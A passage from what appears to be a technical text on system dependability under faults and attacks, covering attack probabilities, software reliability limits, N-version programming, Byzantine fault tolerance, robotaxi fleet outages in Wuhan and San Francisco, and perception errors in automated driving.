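3. Attackers also learn and invent attacks that nobody has listed, so past attacks don't supply stable conditions either.
4. Therefore a figure such as $10^{-4}$ per hour does not describe how the system will fare under attack.

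Littlewood and colleagues hold that probabilities can apply to attacks, although they themselves give the argument for the third step. They say that engineers doing reliability work can in principle list every possible input, but that an attacker's role is sometimes to invent something nobody has thought of. They use probability in the Bayesian sense, as somebody's degree of belief given the evidence. A system's owner does not know which attacks will come, and the attacker does not know which will work, so the two can reasonably hold different probabilities. To the owner, an unforeseen attack also resembles an unforeseen natural event.

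This answers the claim that such a probability is meaningless, but it doesn't make the number stable or easy to agree on. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the actual chance of a dangerous failure, which assessors generally can't know, from the probability they can justify with their evidence. For attacks, that evidence is limited and soon out of date. Two competent assessors might put the drone's attack figure at $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$, and neither would have the data to persuade the other.

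Game theory deals with the second step by modelling the choice. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two drone depots each night, and a saboteur wants to do as much damage as possible. An attack would do $300,000 of damage at the large depot or $100,000 at the small one, but none where the guard is. If the guard is at the large depot with probability $q$, the expected damage is $300,000(1-q)$ from an attack there and $100,000\,q$ from an attack on the small one. The guard's best plan makes the two equal, which gives $q = 3/4$. A similar calculation shows that the saboteur should choose the large depot only a quarter of the time.

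If the company then installs sprinklers that cut the possible damage at the large depot to $100,000, both probabilities become one half, so the saboteur is now twice as likely to attack the other depot. An engineer building a fault tree would probably have entered the old 25 per cent as a fixed number, although it depended partly on the company's own defences.

The model needs its own assumptions, though. Littlewood and colleagues note that an attacker's reward generally differs from the owner's loss. For example, a thief who wants one parcel may care very little about the damage. The calculation also doesn't give the number of saboteurs, so deriving a rate per hour requires outside information.

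### An attack rate inside a safety model

Stochastic models simply assume an attack rate. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023), from City, University of London, presents one such model. In it, a self-driving car meets hazards at random and overlooks 5 per cent of them. Each hazard either goes away or leads to an accident. A safety monitor, a separate device that can override the car's driving system, is meant to prevent accidents. Attacks also arrive at random, and a successful one worsens some of the model's rates until the system recovers.

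Without attacks, the car had a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident in 100 hours. An attack that made the safety monitor ten times worse at handling correctly detected hazards raised this to 14 per cent. Four other forms of compromise, such as making the car overlook more hazards, had almost no effect individually. All five together raised the probability above 90 per cent. Kosari and colleagues conclude that engineers who study one failure at a time may badly underestimate an attacker, who can cause several together.

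Kosari and colleagues acknowledge that the attack figures in the model are guesses. They assumed that an attack occurs every ten hours on average, that half of attacks succeed, and that the system takes an average of 10,000 hours to recover. At those rates, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one attack will succeed in the first 100 hours. If successful attacks were a thousand times rarer, that chance would be 0.5 per cent, and even the worst attack could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the probability of an accident.

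The 90 per cent figure is therefore best read as describing what happens if an attack succeeds. An engineer can use it to identify the safety monitor as the first thing to protect, without knowing how often attacks succeed.

### Design faults have no reliable rate either

The best reply to the case against attack probabilities is that it would also rule out failure rates for systems full of software. Engineers give such rates even though software faults are design mistakes, whose rates are also hard to know.

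Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observe that a program is, strictly speaking, either correct or incorrect. Its failures appear random because the outside world supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order. If each input has a probability $p$ of causing a failure and $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the probability of failure within $t$ hours is

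$$1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

This is the formula for a constant failure rate, with $\lambda = Kp$. But $p$ depends on which inputs arrive as well as on the program, so a rate measured in dry weather may not hold in the rain. The first step of the argument against attack probabilities therefore applies here too.

Testing can't show that a system meets the aircraft target, even if the conditions never change. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

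Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an assessor may conclude from a test with no failures. Suppose the assessor begins by treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the belief in each value is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and averaging the survival probability over those beliefs gives

$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

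Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore justify only 50% confidence in another thousand, and 50% confidence in $10^9$ hours requires $10^9$ hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Other kinds of evidence help, but not enough:

- **Finding and removing bugs.** The common bugs show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.
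- **A good record.** If a company's last ten systems all met the target and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of 11 in 12. That leaves an 8 per cent chance of missing the target.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining unreliable channels does not solve the problem, because someone must then show that the channels fail independently. In the two-channel example, the true probability of losing both channels without an attack was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. A year of continuous testing would have a 96 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, which could easily persuade the engineers that $10^{-8}$ was right. Butler and Finelli warn against this inference. They accept that independence is a reasonable assumption for physical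 breakdowns in hardware with separate housings and power supplies, but not for design faults.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their earlier basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but an assessor who relied on those tests had to trust the simulator. Requirements had nevertheless become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in $10^9$ demands, compared with once in $10^7$ for a reactor 20 years earlier.

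Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with some engineers they respected, who rejected probabilities for design faults altogether as an invitation to self-delusion. In their view, people who argue over which development methods are best are really arguing about how often the resulting systems will fail, and they need probabilities to settle it.

### Random and systematic faults

These results suggest that the division between random and systematic faults may be more fundamental than the one between accidents and attacks. A random fault is a physical breakdown whose timing depends on chance, such as the failure of a worn bearing. A systematic fault is a mistake in a design, specification or setting that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Most attacks on software exploit systematic faults.

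| | Worn-out part | Design fault in ordinary use | Design fault under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the failure | physical chance | an unlucky input | an input somebody chose |
| Do identical copies fail independently? | often, if engineers separate them | no, if they receive the same input | no, and the attacker can target all of them |
| Can testing support $10^{-4}$ per hour? | yes | yes, if the tests resemble real use | no |
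| Can testing support $10^{-9}$ per hour? | not directly, only through calculations from parts | no | no |

Design faults and attacks are similarly hard to assess at a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but at $10^{-4}$ they differ, because failure-free flights can give evidence about design faults. If 100 drones each fly 300 hours without a navigation failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $10^{-4}$ per hour, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures in 30,000 hours. This reasoning applies to design faults as well as worn parts, provided the later flights resemble the earlier ones.

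The company learns almost nothing about attacks from the same 30,000 hours, since perhaps nobody tried one. It could hire people to attack its drones, but it would learn only how well the drones resist those people. The reply therefore works against anyone who quotes $10^{-9}$ for software and then dismisses attack probabilities as unscientific. It doesn't show that attacks are as measurable as design faults, because many systems need only a modest failure rate, which can be demonstrated for design faults with enough hours of operation.

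### What AI does to attackers' effort

Effort has its own weakness as a measure, because new tools can change how much of it an attack takes, as AI systems are now doing. In a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software, along with some they had not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In November 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported a similar effect for the software in internet-connected devices.

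An example from EPICS, a control system for particle accelerators and other large installations, shows why Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure effort instead of time. In October 2026, a security specialist quoted in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) said that four flaws had been in the software for between 14.5 and 31.5 years. An AI research system found them in 3 hours and 49 minutes.

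Finding flaws in embedded devices still takes human work. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search firmware, the software built into devices. The agents identified its open-source components, checked them for known flaws and proposed possible new flaws. But the agents needed people to handle the hardware, and one asked the researchers to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic. An agent also reported blank encryption keys as a vulnerability, then withdrew the claim when the recorded traffic showed that the device never used that part of the code.

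Preparation also matters. GPT-5.4 found the home-altitude flaw in all three trials when Liang and colleagues gave it a hand-picked extract of PX4's code. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the three other models they tried found it when given the full source files. Their search system now selects the extracts automatically, so later users don't have to pick them by hand.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Forescout with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run industrial machinery. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of controller to another. The work took hours and hundreds of dollars, and it left the controller unusable. That result would be a failure for a spy but might be enough for a saboteur. In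 August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were already using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

Lower costs also change which systems are worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that much of the cost of developing an attack doesn't depend on how many people use the target, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. An attack that cost $50,000 to develop and earned $100 per machine would be profitable only if more than 500 machines were vulnerable. If AI cut the cost to $500, six would be enough, and a rare model of drone or pump controller would no longer be protected by being rare.

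In the attack tree for the drone, the software flaw was the most expensive path at $20,000. If AI cuts the cost of that path to $300, it becomes the cheapest, ahead of the jammer and the light. The other two paths cost about the same as before, because an attacker still has to stand near the route or persuade an employee. A statement that the ground station has a 90 per cent chance of withstanding $10,000 of effort therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the attacker may use. AI may also undermine the assumption that attackers act independently. If many of them use the same few models, they will probably find the same flaws at about the same time.

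Defenders can use the same tools, and a company that searches its own software first can remove the flaws that are easiest to find. Whether attackers then have more or less work depends largely on how quickly the fixes reach the machines. An autopilot developer can release an update within days. According to the specialist quoted by The IT Nerd, facilities that run EPICS may leave it unchanged for years, because rebuilding the control system means stopping the experiments.

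## Redundancy, voting and fleet-wide failure

Some flaws in an autopilot will escape every search, so designers also try to stop a single fault from bringing the drone down. The usual method is redundancy, which means carrying more of a component than a flight needs, such as a second battery or three flight computers instead of one. How much this helps depends on what the copies have in common.

### Three computers and a vote

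Suppose a drone has three identical flight computers. A simple circuit called a voter compares their commands and passes on any command that at least two of them produce. Each computer has a probability $p$ of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent. The vote fails if two or three computers break down, so

$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If $p$ is 0.001, the vote fails about three times in a million flights, compared with 1,000 times for a single computer.

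The advantage shrinks as $p$ grows, and if $p$ is above one half, three computers are less reliable than one. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, $p$ reaches one half after about $0.69/\lambda$ hours. Without repair, three computers are more reliable than one at first but have a shorter average life, $5/(6\lambda)$ instead of $1/\lambda$. A delivery drone avoids this problem because engineers can replace a broken computer between flights.

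The calculation covers only independent failures. Identical copies of a program have the same bugs, so they would all produce the same wrong command and the voter would forward it. For example, PX4's home-altitude flaw would leave a drone circling however many flight computers ran the same code. The table compares identical copies with two kinds of redundancy that vary the design.

| What the drone has several of | Helps against a worn-out part? | Helps against a programming mistake? | Helps against an attack? |
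|---|---|---|---|
| Computers running the same program | yes | no | only if the attacker must reach each one separately |
| Programs written by separate teams | yes, if each has its own computer | often | if the attack relies on a flaw in one version |
| Sensors based on different physical principles | yes | not if one faulty program reads them all | if the attack disturbs only one kind of signal |

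### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Separate teams might make different mistakes, so in N-version programming, N teams each write the program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and votes on their outputs. This is the best-known form of design diversity, the use of different designs for the same job. Early predictions of how much it would improve reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

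Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple missile-defence problem, deciding from a set of radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

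Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong or if it crashed.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

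One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

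Their counts also show how much voting would have helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and a group of three deciding by majority failed on about 37, or 19 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one, an improvement of more than 600 times.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped propose N-version programming and later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a casual development process, "classroom programmers", too little testing and too small a problem. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six versions had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

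In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-version experiment had not tested whether versions fail independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's, did test this and also rejected independence. One of the critics had taken part in the NASA study.

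Knight and Leveson have the stronger case in this argument, but their conclusion was narrower than some readers assumed. They said that diversity may improve reliability less than we would expect if versions failed independently, not that it never works.

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions produce the same wrong answer. If all three disagree, the voter can at least detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. How much a missing result matters depends on the machine. They had described a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. That is a reasonable response on a railway, but a drone in the air still needs a command for its motors.

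*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Twenty-three models generated 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the programs that passed, 27 never failed on a million inputs. The others often failed together, with 429 coincident failures compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

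Many of the AI-written programs made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Writing the programs in different languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

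Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average version would have failed about 173 times.

### Diversity against an attacker

These averages describe random inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs deliberately. In the AI experiment, 68 per cent of the possible groups of three never failed, but the other 32 per cent failed on at least one of the million inputs. An attacker who found such an input and could feed it to the system could use it every time. The attacker could also try inputs outside that million.

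Diversity makes some attacks harder. If one version mishandles memory, a message that exploits the flaw may take over that version without affecting the other two. The attacker then has to find a second flaw and trigger both at about the same time. But the versions may share a weakness in their specification. If the specification requires an autopilot to accept unsigned commands, three separately written versions will all accept an attacker's commands.

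Voting also protects only some security attributes. It can preserve integrity and availability when an attacker controls one of three versions, but it does not protect confidentiality. If each version holds the customers' addresses, an attacker needs to break into only one to read them, and the redundancy has increased the number of targets from one to three.

### How many replicas are enough

A replica is one of several computers that do the same job. Suppose that up to $f$ of $n$ replicas are faulty, and that a trusted voter receives every replica's answer directly. In the worst case, all $f$ faulty replicas give the same wrong answer. The $n-f$ correct ones must outnumber them:

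$$n - f > f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 2f + 1$$

Three replicas can therefore outvote one that is faulty, and five can outvote two.

The voter itself may fail or come under attack, so designers sometimes leave it out and have the replicas exchange values and agree on a result. This is harder, because a faulty replica can send different values to different recipients. This can happen even without an attacker, as when a weak transmitter produces a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Computer scientists call such behaviour Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that described the problem in terms of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan.

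Suppose computer A reads a drone's altitude sensor and tells computers B and C whether to climb or descend. B and C then tell each other what they heard. All the working computers must choose the same action, and if A is working, they must choose the one it sent. Without signatures, three computers can't guarantee this if one may be faulty:

1. A works and sends "climb" to both. C is faulty and tells B that A sent "descend". B must climb, because A is working.
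2. A is faulty and sends "climb" to B and "descend" to C. C works and truthfully tells B that A sent "descend".
3. B has received the same messages in both cases, so it must climb in the second case too.
4. By the same reasoning with B and C exchanged, C must descend in the second case. Two working computers now disagree.

Further rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty computer can keep sending whatever fits the false story.

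The result extends to larger numbers. Suppose some method worked for $3f$ replicas with $f$ of them faulty. Three computers could each simulate $f$ of those replicas, and a fault in one computer would then amount to $f$ faulty replicas, which the method can handle. The three computers would have solved the problem that the four steps prove impossible. The method therefore can't exist, and agreement needs

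$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

Four computers, A, B, C and D, can agree on a value even if one of them is faulty. A sends its value to B, C and D, which pass it on to one another, and each takes the majority of the three values it now has. If A works, at most one of those values is false, so the working computers all settle on A's value. If A is faulty, B, C and D all work, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same decision. Larger groups that must tolerate more faults need more rounds of messages, and the method assumes that messages arrive within a known time.

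Digital signatures remove the ambiguity. If A signs its messages, C can't forge them, and if A signs two contradictory messages, B and C can discover this by comparing them. Three computers are then enough to agree despite one fault.

| Task, with up to $f$ faulty replicas | Replicas needed | For $f = 1$ | For $f = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working when faulty replicas only fall silent | $f+1$ | 2 | 3 |
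| Outvote wrong answers with a trusted voter | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Agree without a trusted voter or signatures | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |

The last two formulas hold even if an adversary controls the faulty replicas and coordinates what they send. But the formulas don't predict how large $f$ will be. If all seven replicas run a program that lets one malicious message take over the computer, an attacker can send that message to each of them, and $f$ is seven. Engineers who use these results against attackers therefore need some reason to believe that one method won't compromise all the replicas, such as diversity among them.

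### Recovering from corrupted sensors

Sensors pose a similar problem, but they often measure different things, so a simple vote among their readings often won't work. An estimator has to work out the drone's state, such as its position and speed, when up to $s$ of its sensors may be giving false readings and nobody knows which.

Control engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over some period, together with the commands to its motors, determine its state. Without noise, an estimator can recover the state despite $s$ corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after losing any $2s$ sensors.

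The $2s$ arises because the estimator may ignore a different set of $s$ sensors for each of two candidate states. Suppose states $x$ and $x'$ each fit the readings when the estimator ignores up to $s$ of the $n$ sensors. Then at least $n-2s$ sensors fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, $x$ and $x'$ must be the same.

Suppose the sensors outside two groups of $s$ sensors each can't distinguish state $x$ from state $x'$. When the drone is in $x$, an attacker can make the first group report what it would report in $x'$. The estimator would receive the same readings if the drone were in $x'$ and the attacker had made the second group report what it would report in $x$, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart.

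The total number of sensors doesn't alone determine whether an estimator can identify a faulty one. For example, a drone might have two position sensors and two speed sensors, with one position sensor consistently placing it 30 metres further east than the other. The speed readings are consistent with either position, because a constant position error doesn't affect speed. The estimator can therefore detect a fault but can't tell which position is right. With three position sensors and one speed sensor, it could, because removing any two sensors would still leave at least one position sensor.

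Real readings contain noise, so an attacker can still hide a small error within the normal scatter. Searching for the false sensors can also take a lot of computation. If five of 20 sensors are false, there are 15,504 possible combinations.

The number $s$ has the same weakness as $f$. A spoofer's signal reaches all three satellite receivers on a drone, even though they may count as three position sensors. A satellite receiver, a camera and a radio beacon are a better choice because an attacker would have to deceive each in a different way.

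### Wuhan, March 2026

A robotaxi may have spare computers and sensors and still depend on the same mobile network, remote staff and software as every other car in its fleet. On 31 March 2026, many of the Apollo Go robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). The police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt.

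FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car stopped after a turn. The screen showed a driving-system fault and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports complaints from others about unreachable hotlines and slow responses, which suggests that the stoppage also overwhelmed the staff meant to handle it.

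The cause is still not public. In September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed. A professor at Tongji University quoted in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation. 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped as their safety strategy required, but it cites no official finding. The shared dependency was therefore probably the cloud platform or the link to it.

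China responded by suspending new permits in April. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* reports that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand into more cities. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and that some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits. By August, people could again book Apollo Go cars in some outlying parts of Wuhan.

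Stopping may be reasonable for one car that loses contact. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that the designers may not have considered what happens to traffic when many cars stop at once.

Averages can hide this difference. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any hour because of its own faults. About one car stops per hour, and a small recovery crew can deal with it. Now suppose the cars never fail, but the cloud service they all need has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. The average is still one stopped car per hour, but all 1,000 cars stop at once about every six weeks.

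### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco shared a dependency on remote staff. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited and added to the congestion.

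A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog grows. If the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, nobody waits long. If a blackout raises requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Doubling the staff would have prevented this, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

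Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor handling of the queue may cause longer delays than a shortage of staff would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff release them matters. A system that treats each car separately may answer the car at the back of a jam before the one at the front. Smith also says the blackout may have cut the wireless links, in which case no number of staff could have helped.

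Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. In the 2004 terms, this looks like a specification fault that stayed dormant until the fleet and the blackout were both large enough. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began rolling out an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can pass dark signals more decisively.

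### Could somebody do it on purpose?

No source reports an attack in either city, but an attacker might be able to cause similar failures. If losing the cloud link stops a car, the attacker could jam the mobile signal on one road or flood the company's servers with network traffic. The jammer would affect only nearby cars, whereas an attack on the servers might stop cars in every city they serve. A second mobile network would protect against a breakdown of the first, but not against a server failure or a jammer that covers both networks.

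An attacker could overload the remote staff without breaking into any of the robotaxi company's systems, by causing many cars to need help at the same time. A blackout does this, so people who attack a power grid might jam a city's streets with robotaxis without intending to. With extra staff, an attacker would have to affect more cars, but reducing how often cars need help is probably better. Waymo's remedy does this, although its information about power cuts becomes another input that the whole fleet shares, and Waymo has to protect it from falsification.

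A car that can leave the traffic lane and park without outside help is less vulnerable to both kinds of attack. The same 凤凰网科技 commentary says a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated cars to use their onboard systems to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This protects against a broken server as well as an attacker, because the response doesn't depend on why the link was lost. It doesn't help if the onboard software fails.

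### Updates that reach every vehicle

Waymo can correct its whole fleet with a wireless (over-the-air) software update, but a mistake in the update also reaches every vehicle. In a documented case on a small scale, an update brought down two of Amazon's MK30 drones. Spare computers on each drone would not have prevented the crashes if they had received the same update.

Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by updating a few vehicles first. If the update causes one flight in 100 to fail, 300 trial flights have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault before the rest of the fleet is at risk. The trial has to resemble later use.

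A gradual release protects much less against a malicious update than against an accidental fault. An attacker who gets harmful code into an update can set it to activate on a date after the trial, when every vehicle has it. As with commands, digital signatures stop outsiders but not insiders or honest mistakes.

Vehicles can also keep the previous software version and return to it if the new one malfunctions. This helps with a car that won't start, but not with a drone whose motors have just stopped at 200 feet. It also lets an attacker restore an old version with a known flaw. A company can block versions older than a certain release, but if a fault has been dormant since that release, its engineers can no longer go back to a version without it.

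## Perception errors in automated driving

The cars in a robotaxi fleet also share their perception software, which uses camera, lidar and radar readings to identify and locate what is on the road. Much of this software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing rules for recognizing, say, a pedestrian. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels often enough.

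The word "fault" is hard to apply to perception errors. Suppose a network overlooks a pedestrian in a reflective jacket. The car's picture of the road is wrong, which is an error in the 2004 sense, but its cause is difficult to name. The hardware works, the code runs as its programmers intended, and the network does what its training rewarded, which was to be right on most examples. An investigator could blame the training data for containing too few such jackets, but no line of code needs correcting. Nor can the network be checked against a complete specification, because nobody can describe what every pedestrian looks like from every angle. Uber's car in Tempe likewise failed to recognize a pedestrian even though no part had broken.

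### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Car engineers have a separate vocabulary for such cases. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, in which a system departs from its specified behaviour. ISO 21448 complements it and covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes ISO 21448's definition of SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies.

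A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can technically do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a front radar's limited range as an example of a technical limit, and *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives an object detector's misclassifications as an example of an insufficiency. A triggering condition is a circumstance in which an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the condition first makes one component produce a dangerously wrong output, which then contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle.

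This sequence resembles the chain from fault to failure, with the insufficiency as a dormant fault and the triggering condition as what activates it. But an insufficiency doesn't imply that anybody made a mistake, and engineers can rarely remove it altogether, so they try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, including those they don't yet know about.

Clothing can be a triggering condition. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three production cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Each car approached a crossing mannequin at 40 kilometres an hour in the dark, under various levels of street lighting. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of trials, the Mazda in 88 per cent and the Subaru in 2 per cent. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the mannequin wore black with reflective strips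 on its limbs and joints, although such strips help human drivers recognize a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline. They also warn that standard test mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin rather than for real pedestrians.

These systems are improving. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by AAA, the US motoring organization, cars avoided a pedestrian at night 60 per cent of the time in 2025, compared with never in 2019. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects, improving avoidance in some cases and preventing detection entirely in others.

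### The Waymo construction-zone recall

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to the company's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

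According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Only the first is a perception error, since a car can identify every cone correctly and still choose the wrong path. Another Waymo recall, from May, is a clearer example of a wrong response, which better cameras would not correct. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might detect a flooded lane that it could not safely cross, and slow down without stopping.

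Waymo estimated that all the recalled cars had the construction-zone defect. They all ran the affected software and so had the insufficiency, but it put people at risk only where a car met the triggering condition. The shared software also makes it less surprising that seven cars made the same mistake on one day.

Waymo addressed both causes with a software update that recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is a useful precaution because the software can do it before it is certain that the car is in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that enters one. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

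Other triggering conditions may remain after the update. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

An adversary can create a triggering condition instead of waiting for one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, notes that SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes attacks. An engineer assessing a perception model therefore has to consider separately the triggering conditions that arise without an attack and those an adversary creates.

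Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input such as a camera image, $y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the loss, a number that measures how bad a wrong answer is. If $D$ is the distribution of scenes that the vehicle meets and $A$ is the set of inputs that an adversary can produce, with their correct answers, then

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in A} \ell(f(x),y)$$

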